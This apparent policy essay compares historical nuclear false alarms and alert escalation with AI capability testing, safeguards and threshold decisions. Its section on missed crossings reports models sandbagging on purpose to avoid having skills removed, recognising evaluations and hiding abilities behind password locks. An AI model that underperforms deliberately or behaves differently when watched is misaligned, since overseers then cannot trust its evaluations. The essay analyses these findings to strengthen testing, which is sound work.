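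The White House file on the incident, *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), includes an account that Harold Brown, by then secretary of defense, wrote for President Carter. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began the procedures for a real one, and the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed contradictions, because they also received some data directly from the sensors. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches.

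Brown wrote that the conference had conclusively judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from when the data appeared to when NORAD assessed that no attack was under way. In the meantime, at least ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

Accounts differ on how far the alert spread. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, reports that Minuteman missile crews received a preliminary warning, and Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, describes bombers and missiles on full alert. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the military's records, but he also wanted to reassure the president.

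NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests, but officials refused for lack of funds. After the incident, NORAD got a separate test centre for $16 million. Brown told Carter that new rules had already made a repeat impossible. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

The next serious alarm had a different cause. NORAD continuously sent a message to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent circuit began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

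Brown's report to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and the Senate inquiry together give this sequence:

| Time after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | At about 2:26 a.m., SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles. The number rose eighteen seconds later and soon reached 200. |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC ordered its alert crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD told SAC that it had no sign of a launch. The display then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. |
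| 6 minutes | SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by early-warning radars. |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's display began to show 200 missiles, and the duty officer convened a missile display conference. Soon the display showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed. |
| 32 minutes | A threat assessment conference ended. SAC ended its alert a minute later. |

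Officers doubted the warning from the start. The sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack and differed between command posts. The duty officer called the threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference also set off standard precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was wrong. The president's airborne command post had already taxied into position for take-off, according to a White House fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser.

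No false data appeared on NORAD's own missile-warning display, because the fault occurred after its computers had finished their analysis. NORAD also had no display showing what it sent to everyone else. On 6 June it ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings came back. A software patch meant to catch the error failed, and SAC crews started their engines again. But Brown later told Carter that tests had not made the suspected circuit fail again.

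NORAD then changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and added a display of its outgoing messages. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to unleashing nuclear war, because people had corrected the computer error. But five years later, GAO auditors testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Scott Sagan argued that officials blamed a cheap chip for what were really design flaws in the command system. He also thought officers might have been jumpier if the alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

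### The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a bunker south of Moscow. A new satellite system had reported the launch of an American missile, and then four more. The Soviet Union had rushed the system into service to get about thirty minutes' warning of an attack instead of the fifteen its radars might give.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, had about ten minutes to judge the warning, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). He had learned in briefings that an American attack would be massive, so five missiles made no sense as the start of a war. The ground radars showed nothing. He reported a false alarm, though he was not certain it was one.

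Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) reconstructed the likely cause in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The satellite viewed the American missile fields from a shallow angle so that reflected sunlight would pass through enough air to become too weak to cause a false alarm. But near the autumn equinox the sun, the missile fields and the satellite lined up, and high clouds over a base in Montana probably reflected sunlight towards the satellite. The system reported more launches as different clouds caught the light. The next year the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the same fields from a very different angle.

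Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces and one of the three researchers, disputes the common view that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. In Korducki's *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025), he explains that the alert went automatically to higher command centres and that Petrov could neither order nor stop a launch. Soviet leaders would first have issued a preliminary command, and would have decided to fire only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. Western researchers know these procedures less well than the American ones. Podvig had also called the incident "all but disastrous" in a 2000 article.

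Petrov's reasoning was sound for the evidence he had, but it depended on luck. Forden points out that if the sunlight had produced hundreds of false launch detections, the warning would have looked like the attack Soviet officers expected.

### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from Norway's northern coast to study the northern lights. Officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in north-western Russia detected it but could not immediately identify it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). Its path resembled that of an American submarine-launched missile meant to explode high above Russia and blind its radars before a larger attack.

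Norway had told Russia and more than thirty other countries about the launch, but the notice did not reach the radar operators. Within minutes the operators could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and the alert ended. Forden adds that Russian satellites were monitoring the American missile fields at the time and must have shown no sign of a wider attack.

It is unclear whether the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin on the day of the launch. He announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which links the president to his military commanders, for the first time. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) compares Western and Russian accounts. A former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and finds it plausible that officials staged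 the briefcase scene afterwards. Within two days, the Russian newspaper Kommersant suggested that Yeltsin was reminding the West of Russia's power while its army struggled in Chechnya. Of the four alarms, this one has the weakest evidence of real danger, though Western writers often call it the worst.

### What a second test adds

A test can be right most of the time and still produce mostly false alarms if the capability it tests for is rare. Suppose that 1 in 50 of the models a developer tests has crossed a capability threshold, and that the test catches 90 percent of crossings and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other models. Out of 1,000 models, 20 have crossed, and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 that have not crossed. Only 18 of the 116 flagged models, or about 16 percent, have therefore crossed the threshold.

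If the developer gives every flagged model a second test that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first, that test will flag on average 16.2 of the 18 real crossings (90 percent) and 9.8 of the 98 false alarms (10 percent). A model flagged twice then has about a 62 percent chance of having really crossed (16.2 out of 26). But the developer also misses 19 percent of real crossings instead of 10, because only 81 percent are caught by both tests (0.9 × 0.9).

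A developer more worried about missed crossings could act when either test is positive. It would then miss 1 percent of crossings, but only one alarm in ten would be real.

All of these gains depend on the tests' errors being independent. Suppose half of the first test's 98 false alarms come from a flaw that the second test shares. The second test repeats those 49 and, by chance, about 3 of the others. A model flagged twice then has a 24 percent chance of having crossed the threshold. If the tests share all their flaws, the chance stays at 16 percent.

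| When the developer acts | Crossings missed | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One test is positive | 10% | 16% |
| Two independent tests are both positive | 19% | 62% |
| Either of two independent tests is positive | 1% | 10% |
| Both are positive, but half the false alarms have a shared cause | 19% | 24% |

The nuclear cases show how easily people can mistake repetition for confirmation. In 1983 Petrov's system reported five launches, but all five reports came from one satellite detecting the same sunlight. In November 1979 four command posts displayed a false attack warning that came from one computer. Each time, information from outside the faulty part of the system helped the officers.

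AI tests often share flaws. Two sets of biology questions, for example, may both overstate the ability of a model that has memorised textbook answers. A trial with human novices is more independent, because its result depends on what people manage to do with the model's help. Outside testers who use their own tools and prompts also add some independence, though less if they start from the developer's tests.

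The meaning of a positive result also depends on how likely a crossing was before the test. If 1 model in 5 had crossed instead of 1 in 50, a single positive result would mean a 69 percent chance of a real crossing. NORAD made a similar adjustment in a crisis. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) reports that NORAD treated intelligence about Soviet intentions as a third source, equal in weight to satellites and radars, and needed positive signs from any two. When intelligence already suggested war, a false reading from one kind of sensor could meet that requirement. NORAD might even have counted an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack. This would have removed much of the protection when a mistake was most dangerous, and false warnings did occur during the Cuban missile crisis.

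The same adjustment is usually sensible for AI. When each new model is more capable than the last, a developer has good reason to take a positive result more seriously than it did a year earlier.

### The precautionary activations of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with the ASL-3 safeguards, which no earlier model had required. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the company explained that it had not determined whether the model had crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had ruled this out for every previous model but could not do so for Claude Opus 4.

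Part of the evidence was a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored 63 percent on average, while a control group without it scored 25 percent. However, a written plan is much easier to produce than a weapon.

OpenAI took the same kind of step in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It classified the system as High for biology and chemistry and turned on the matching safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its definition of High. It treated GPT-5's reasoning model the same way in August.

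Better evidence came in February 2026, when *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reported a randomised trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices had attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but their 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

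These results suggest that the 2025 alarms may have been false, at least for hands-on work by novices. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit, and the interval includes a more than twofold increase in success. The trial does show that scores on written work can overstate what a novice can do in a laboratory.

Even if the alarms were false, the safeguards were useful, because Anthropic and OpenAI had them running and could find their weaknesses before releasing the more capable models that followed. The drawbacks were noticeable but bearable. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version of the filters Anthropic later used at ASL-3 increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. Some of those refusals would have gone to biologists with legitimate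 questions.

### How tests miss real crossings

We can learn much less from the nuclear record about missed crossings, because no nuclear attack took place for the sensors to miss. According to Forden, American satellites detected every Scud missile that Iraq launched in the 1991 Gulf War. But Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers busy tracing false data could have recognised a real attack that began during the confusion.

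AI tests can fail to show that a model has crossed a threshold for at least three reasons. One is saturation, when models do so well on a test that it can no longer distinguish between them. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 6 to 98 hours, and METR warned that its set of tasks was nearly saturated. A developer with a threshold at 40 hours could not have told from this estimate whether the model had crossed it.

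A developer can avoid missing a capability threshold crossing if it treats a saturated test as a reason for caution. The danger is that staff will instead rely on weaker evidence to rule out a crossing, as Anthropic did with its survey of 16 employees.

Another cause is weak elicitation, which means failing to get a model to show the most it can do. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, and 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to organisers' figures quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure a dangerous ability, but if a weapons or hacking test had a gap that large, the choice of setup could determine whether a model crossed a threshold.

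The third cause is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which has no close parallel in missile warning. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, when it tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. That figure comes from tests of behaviour and does not show that the model hid any ability, but it makes good conduct in those tests weaker evidence of good conduct elsewhere.

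Models can also hide abilities. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave models documentation stating that a high arithmetic score would lead to the removal of their mathematical skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy dropped from 99 percent to 34 percent. The researchers designed the test to provoke this, so the result is evidence that models can underperform on purpose, but it doesn't show how often they do so in ordinary tests.

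NORAD solved its false alarm problem in 1980 by making test messages look different from real warnings. AI testers instead need tests that a model cannot distinguish from ordinary use. A model that can tell the difference may hold back on every test of the same kind, so adding more of them will not help. Training a copy of the model on the task is a more independent check. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) tried this on models trained to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations of the skill was often enough to bring it back without the password.

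Missed crossings matter most when a model is already close to the threshold. Suppose half of such models have crossed it, and the test wrongly flags 10 percent of those that haven't. If the test catches 90 percent of crossings, a model that passes has a 10 percent chance of having crossed. If the test catches only half because of poor elicitation, the chance is 36 percent, so a negative result from a weak test is a poor reason to leave the safeguards off.

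### Which error costs more

A president who launches missiles on a false warning starts a nuclear war. Even the twice-confirmed alarm in the earlier example would be wrong 38 percent of the time, which is far too often to justify a launch. Waiting is also less risky than it may seem, because the submarines at sea would probably survive a real attack and could still retaliate.

For an AI developer, by contrast, missing a real crossing usually does more harm than responding to a false alarm. If the chance of a real crossing is 16 percent, about five of every six precautionary activations of safeguards are unnecessary. Safeguards that work perfectly are still worth activating if a missed crossing would do more than about 5.4 times as much harm as an unnecessary activation (98 false alarms for every 18 real crossings). If the safeguards prevent only half the harm, the ratio has to be about 11.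 The harm from a catastrophe involving a biological weapon would exceed either threshold many times over.

The order to start the bombers' engines is the better nuclear parallel for activating AI safeguards as a precaution. Brown told Carter in June 1980 that SAC had to raise the bombers' alert status on any missile warning, "however unlikely" it might later seem, because aircraft on the ground had so little time to escape, according to a Department of Defense memo. Hart and Goldwater agreed that this was prudent, since crews could shut the engines down and needed further orders to attack. SAC still added a check against direct sensor data. An adversary might also see a bomber alert and respond, a risk that AI safeguards mostly do not carry.

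Pausing development is a much more disruptive response to a capability test than adding filters or tightening security. A pause may delay useful products and research for months, and a developer that stops alone may lose ground to a less careful one. Asking for independent confirmation before a long pause is reasonable, provided that less disruptive safeguards are in place while the testers work.

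Repeated false alarms may also lead people to stop believing real ones. Brown told Carter he was determined that false alarms should not "cause a real alarm to be ignored". After the November 1979 incident Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". In 1985 the GAO found that false events had continued despite NORAD's repairs.

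AI safeguards could lose support in the same way if staff and customers put up with them for years without seeing evidence that the danger was real. Developers can limit this by checking afterwards which alarms were right, as the laboratory trial began to do for the models of 2025. NORAD had neglected this. Its spokesmen told the senators that its equipment might send out false data two or three times a year, but nobody had kept a record before June 1980.

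## When did raising the alert itself raise the danger?

Acting on an uncertain warning makes sense only if the precaution is fairly safe, and some nuclear precautions were not. A higher alert level protected forces against surprise attack, but it could make war by mistake more likely. The other side might respond with its own alert. Hurried crews might bypass safety controls, and leaders might leave decisions about nuclear weapons to officers far from the capital. More aircraft in the air meant more accidents. People who expected an attack were more likely to mistake an ambiguous signal for one.

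When two countries respond to each other's alerts, readiness can rise well beyond what either intended. Suppose one country raises its readiness by one unit, and each country then answers every rise by the other with a rise *r* times as large. If *r* is less than 1, the first country ends up 1/(1 − *r*²) units higher and the second *r*/(1 − *r*²) units higher. With *r* at 0.5, that is about 1.3 and 0.7 units. With *r* at 0.9, it is about 5.3 and 4.7. If *r* is 1 or more, readiness keeps rising until both sides are fully prepared for war. Real alerts do not come in units, but in this model the strength of each side's response can matter more than the size of the first step.

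### The mobilisations of July 1914

The standard example of interacting alerts predates nuclear weapons. On 28 July 1914 Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, which Russia supported. Tsar Nicholas II approved a general mobilisation the next day, withdrew the order that evening after a telegram from the German emperor, Wilhelm II, and gave it again on 30 July. His generals had warned that mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone would disrupt any later mobilisation against Germany. Germany demanded that Russia stop mobilising, then declared war on 1 August.

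Russian mobilisation was threatening because of Germany's war plan. German generals expected to fight France and Russia together, and meant to defeat France in about six weeks, before the slower Russian army was ready. Each day of Russian preparation used up some of that time. Other armies could mobilise and then wait at the border, but the German plan required troops to enter Luxembourg and Belgium almost immediately to seize railways and the fortress city of Liège. In the model's terms, Germany's response was larger than the step that provoked it.

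In *War by Timetable* (1969), the historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that such plans pushed governments into a war they had not intended. His best evidence is an argument in Berlin on 1 August 1914. Wilhelm hoped that Britain and France would stay out and wanted to send the whole army against Russia. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him that nobody could improvise the deployment of so many men. Yet the general who had run the army's railway section later published a book to show that his staff could have done it.

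In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), Marc Trachtenberg disputed the idea that leaders lost control. He argued that the Russian and German governments understood that a Russian general mobilisation would very probably mean war, and that the Russians ordered it anyway because they already thought war was almost certain. Germany had also encouraged Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia, knowing that Russia might intervene. These deliberate choices seem a better explanation for the war than a loss of control. The mobilisation timetables help explain why diplomats had so little time to stop it, but governments had also chosen those plans, years earlier in peacetime.

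President Kennedy had read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of the summer of 1914, before the Cuban missile crisis. According to his brother Robert, he did not want anyone to write a comparable book called *The Missiles of October*.

### The American alert of October 1962

On 22 October 1962 Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and American forces around the world went to DEFCON 3. Two days later, Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2. It kept about an eighth of its B-52 bombers in the air at all times with nuclear weapons on board, and sent shorter-range bombers to civilian airfields so that one attack could not destroy them all. Soviet forces also raised their alert level, though not as far, according to the Arms Control Association.

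Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) is the main study of what went wrong during this alert. Sagan used declassified records to test two theories about organisations that run dangerous technology. The optimistic theory is that good training, strict discipline and backup systems can make accidents extremely rare. The pessimistic theory is that some accidents are unavoidable when a system's parts depend closely on one another and interact in unforeseen ways, and that backups can increase the risk by adding complexity. Sagan had expected the nuclear record to favour the optimistic theory but found a good deal of support for the pessimistic one.

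The most famous incident began around midnight on 25 October, when a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. The guard shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm that also alerted other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, one that meant a Soviet attack had begun and ordered interceptors to take off. According to Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could’ve Blown Up the World* (2021), based partly on an interview with Sagan, the pilots started their engines. An officer telephoned Duluth, learned that there was no attack, and drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

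The alert had made this mistake more dangerous in several ways. The Air Force had dispersed 161 interceptors across the northern United States, armed with nuclear missiles meant to destroy groups of Soviet bombers in the air. Each aircraft had one pilot, and Sagan told Racket that only the pilot's "determination and training" prevented the weapon's use. One of the men waiting at Volk Field recalled that they had never flown with a nuclear weapon on board. Sagan adds in his book that the pilots had been told to expect no practice drills at DEFCON 3, so they had good reason to think the alarm was real. Even so, he thinks all-out nuclear war would have required many more steps.

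A few hours later, at four in the morning on 26 October, Vandenberg Air Force Base in California fired an Atlas intercontinental missile over the Pacific. The base had scheduled the test before the crisis, but SAC had since put nuclear warheads on the nine other missiles there, according to Connor's *Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis*, a report in The Independent on Sagan's findings. Nobody responsible for the test had considered that Soviet intelligence might know about the warheads and mistake the launch for an attack. Political leaders in Washington did not know about the launch. Michael Krepon points out in *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) that the Soviet Union fortunately had no early-warning satellite in 1962.

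On 27 October an American U-2 lost its way and entered Soviet airspace during a flight to the North Pole to sample the air for traces of Soviet nuclear tests. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. American fighters took off from Alaska to protect it, and because of the alert they carried nuclear missiles. The pilot, Charles Maultsby, had run out of fuel but glided out of Soviet airspace before the fighters reached him, according to *5 Cold War Close Calls*. The next day Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that, at such a tense moment, Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the aircraft for a nuclear bomber.

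Early on 28 October a radar in Moorestown, New Jersey, which the Air Force had hurriedly turned towards Cuba during the crisis, reported to NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa*, an operator had loaded a test tape simulating such an attack just as a satellite happened to come into view. Connor reports that officers discovered the error only when no explosion followed. Seventeen years later, in November 1979, NORAD again mistook a simulated attack for a real one.

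### Safety controls and the authority to fire

The incident that most worried Sagan's readers took place at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, where the Air Force was rushing its first Minuteman missiles into service. A launch was supposed to need commands from two separate control centres, but only one was working, so officers gave themselves the means to launch the missiles on their own. According to Connor, Sagan also found that someone altered the evidence when investigators examined the incident after the crisis.

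Nuclear systems rely on several safeguards so that one failure does not cause a disaster. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that in most past incidents only one or two things went wrong. However, the pressure of a crisis can weaken several safeguards at once. Suppose a system has four independent safeguards, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. The chance that all four fail is 1 in 100 million. If a hurried crew disables one, and fatigue and confusion raise the failure rate of the others to 1 in 10, the chance of total failure rises to 1 in 1,000, which is 100,000 times as high.

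Authority over nuclear weapons was also less centralised than the public assumed. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him in a memo that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Soviet military action and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war "on his own initiative" (quoted in Leitenberg, 1995, *Nuclear Weapons and 50 Years of International Political History*). Leitenberg also cites Daniel Ellsberg, then a government consultant, who later said that a low-level commander could have sent off nuclear weapons during the missile crisis and that Kennedy was very worried about it.

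If only the president could order retaliation, an enemy could hope to prevent it by destroying Washington, so there was a serious reason to pass authority downward. But commanders with authority to fire had to judge an attack from what they could see locally, perhaps without contact with anyone else.

On 27 October American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The charges were too weak to sink it, but its captain took them for an attack. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. In Krepon's account, three officers voted on whether to fire it, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. Witnesses disagree about how close the captain came to firing, so the story is better evidence of how much power the crew had than of exactly what they decided.

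### Accidents on airborne alert

Keeping bombers in the air protected them from a surprise attack on their bases, but it also meant some would crash with nuclear weapons on board. The United States officially counts around 35 major nuclear weapon accidents, and Leitenberg thinks the real number is higher. These accidents were most frequent when SAC flew armed bombers on airborne alert. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its tanker over Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosives in two of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium across farmland, but neither bomb produced a nuclear explosion.

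Two years later another B-52 crashed near the American base at Thule in Greenland. It had been monitoring the base's early-warning radar so that SAC could check whether a sudden loss of contact meant an attack or a broken cable. Sagan pointed out that if the bomber had crashed into the radar station, SAC would have lost contact with both at once, as it might in a Soviet attack. A flight meant to prevent a false alarm could therefore have caused one. SAC stopped flying armed bombers on airborne alert soon afterwards.

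Leitenberg doubts that an accident of this sort would have started a war. He notes that none of half a dozen major American studies of the risk in the 1980s considered it as a cause. He thinks officers would recognise a real accident, even in a crisis. He was more concerned about encounters between the two sides in which each government had to interpret something the other had chosen to do. Reconnaissance flights over Soviet territory were one example, so by his standard the stray U-2 was more dangerous than the bear.

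His argument is reasonable for an isolated accident in peacetime, but it is less reassuring about October 1962, when several mistakes happened within four days. The peaceful ending is weak evidence that the risk was small, because even if a crisis of that kind had a 25 percent chance of ending in nuclear war, peace would still be three times as likely as war.

### Was there a war scare in November 1983?

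Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise came at a tense time. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, in October the United States had invaded Grenada, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Western Europe. In the script, Soviet troops invaded West Germany under cover of chemical weapons, and NATO eventually answered with nuclear strikes.

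Leonard Perroots was then head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe. *End of Tour Report Addendum* (Perroots, 1989), a memo he wrote before retiring, describes an unusual Soviet alert that began on the evening of 2 November. Fighter-bomber regiments in East Germany had orders to arm one squadron each and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness. If the order applied to all of them, it covered at least 108 aircraft. One squadron asked to leave off a piece of jamming equipment because of an unexpected problem with the aircraft's weight and balance. Perroots's analysts took this to mean that the squadron was loading real weapons in a combination it had never carried before.

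Perroots's commander, General Billy Minter, asked whether to raise the alert level of American forces. Perroots advised waiting because the evidence was too weak. In December another intelligence report described an alert throughout a second Soviet air force command, including "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known this in November.

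Perroots also learned from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, that analysts in Moscow had predicted a Western attack would come from a readiness state called Orange. Able Archer had simulated State Orange from its first day. Perroots asked what might have happened if the Americans had begun preparing real aircraft as well.

In *Comments on Memorandum of Lieutenant General Perroots*, the CIA found nothing in Perroots's account to change its broader view of Soviet intentions, and noted that no other Soviet strategic forces had gone to such a high alert. But it took his point about the American side seriously, recognising that another officer in his position might recommend a precautionary alert with "serious escalatory consequences".

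Perroots's memo prompted an investigation by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent group that advised the White House. The board's 1990 review concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015) presented the review as proof that the war scare was real. Soviet records published by the National Security Archive (2018) also suggest that senior figures in the military, the intelligence services and the Politburo feared, to varying degrees, that the exercises might hide a first strike.

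The historian Simon Miles disagrees in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), where he finds the best evidence in the archives of the Soviet Union's allies. East German officers knew the exercise script in advance and noted that it did not reflect NATO's real assessment of the international situation. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. A Soviet general recalled that his side listened to the circuits NATO would use to order a nuclear strike and expected to recognise a real order. The Politburo discussed domestic business when it met on 15 November.

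Miles also argues that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to nuclear use, and that commanders who feared the exercise concealed an attack would hardly have relaxed then. In *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021), he responds to the release of Perroots's memo by pointing out that a report of unusual equipment on aircraft does not prove that crews had loaded nuclear weapons. He adds that Perroots changed his mind mostly because of Gordievsky's account, which rests on one man's memory of a telegram that nobody has found in the archives.

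Miles is probably right that Soviet leaders did not come close to ordering an attack. His evidence is weaker on what commanders of the alerted air units believed, because many Soviet military and KGB records remain closed and the officers he quotes spoke years later. The American record has also become harder to use. In 2025 the State Department removed 15 pages about Able Archer from its official history, according to the National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* (2025), which republished them.

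Perroots's advice was sensible whether the Soviet alert was routine or came from real fear. A routine alert needed no response, and if the Soviets were afraid, seeing Americans arm aircraft would probably have made them more so. He later suggested moving the exercise away from the Soviet holiday on 7 November, which would have been easy to do. Soviet aircraft had stopped flying for a week in 1983, a possible sign of preparation for war, and American analysts missed it partly because they expected few flights around the holiday.

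### What the alerts protected

Staying at a low level of readiness could also be dangerous. If bombers are lined up at a few known bases, an enemy might be able to destroy most of them at once, which gives it a reason to strike first in a crisis. Dispersing them weakens that reason. Soviet precautions could have the same effect. The CIA judged that several taken between 1982 and 1984 together made the Soviet Union and its allies less vulnerable to a surprise attack. One was the decision in 1984 not to send military trucks to help with the harvest, apparently for the only time since the Second World War.

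There is little sign that Khrushchev was planning an attack in 1962, so it is harder to show that the alert deterred one. The alert may have made him more willing to compromise, but the American blockade, the threat of an invasion of Cuba and his own fear of losing control may also have done so.

The same alert often included some steps that protected the force and others that added danger. Moving bombers to more airfields made them harder to destroy and gave no one new power to start a war. Bypassing the launch controls at Malmstrom added only a few missiles to a force that already had far more weapons than the Soviet Union, but it removed a barrier to an unauthorised launch.

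American officials gradually learned to make alerts less dangerous. When Robert McNamara became secretary of defense in 1961, he found that the Strategic Air Command's only plan for its bombers on ground alert was to launch all of them. Nobody could call them back until they reached a line on the way to the Soviet Union. McNamara asked for plans to launch them in stages and recall them earlier, which he thought would make a false alarm less likely to start a war. After the Cuban missile crisis, the government moved faster to fit nuclear weapons with locks that needed a code from higher authority. Harold Brown, who helped develop these controls, recalled that officials had decided military discipline was not enough.

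### Which dangers have a counterpart in AI?

The best evidence of a precaution causing trouble in AI comes from cybersecurity. AI models can now find software flaws very quickly, so organisations are rushing to install fixes (patches) before attackers exploit the flaws. A patch can break the system it is meant to protect, especially if engineers skip some of the usual tests. Several large organisations, including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US National Security Agency, suffered technology outages in November 2026. The director of national intelligence blamed the agency's outage on this kind of patching, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026).

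That supports a claim about only one outage. Microsoft said that AI did not cause its own outage, and officials and companies saw no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. In both the patching and the rush to ready the Minuteman missiles, people who feared an attack had a reason to skip their usual checks. Delaying a patch is also risky, since an attacker may use a known flaw at any time. Engineers can reduce both risks by installing an urgent patch on a small group of machines first and keeping a quick way to reverse it.

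Another danger arises when a developer keeps a powerful model from the public but continues to use it internally. The public is safer from misuse, but the model may be writing code and running experiments inside the company, where outsiders cannot see what it does. The Hugging Face breach involved an unreleased OpenAI model. This does not prove that withholding a model makes such incidents more likely, because OpenAI might have used the model the same way even if it had planned to release it the next week. The breach is still a good reason to apply monitoring and access controls as soon as staff start using a model, whatever the company decides about release.

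Restricting access could also concentrate power. Suppose a model is so good at hacking that its developer offers it only to its own staff, a few approved companies and the government. This keeps it away from most criminals but gives those with access an advantage over everyone else. Cold War alerts tended to do the reverse, spreading control of weapons to more people. The locks that followed moved control back up the chain of command but didn't protect against a reckless president. Anthropic takes the danger seriously enough to recommend that developers guard against misuse by their own staff, including the chief executive. So far, the concern rests more on argument than on any known case of someone using a restricted model to seize power.

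Testing can add a danger of its own. If researchers train a copy of a model to reveal a hidden ability, or to stop refusing requests, that copy is more useful to a thief than the original. A developer could run such tests in a more secure system and delete the copy afterwards. The risk is plausible, but no known theft prompted this precaution.

The closest AI counterpart to interacting alerts is a company's announcement that its model has crossed a capability threshold. Competitors may conclude that they are falling behind and speed up. This is plausible but hard to test, because the leading companies were already racing before any of them announced a crossing, so a speedup afterward would not show that the announcement caused it. Keeping the crossing secret would avoid that risk but give governments and other developers less time to prepare.

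### Checking a response before using it

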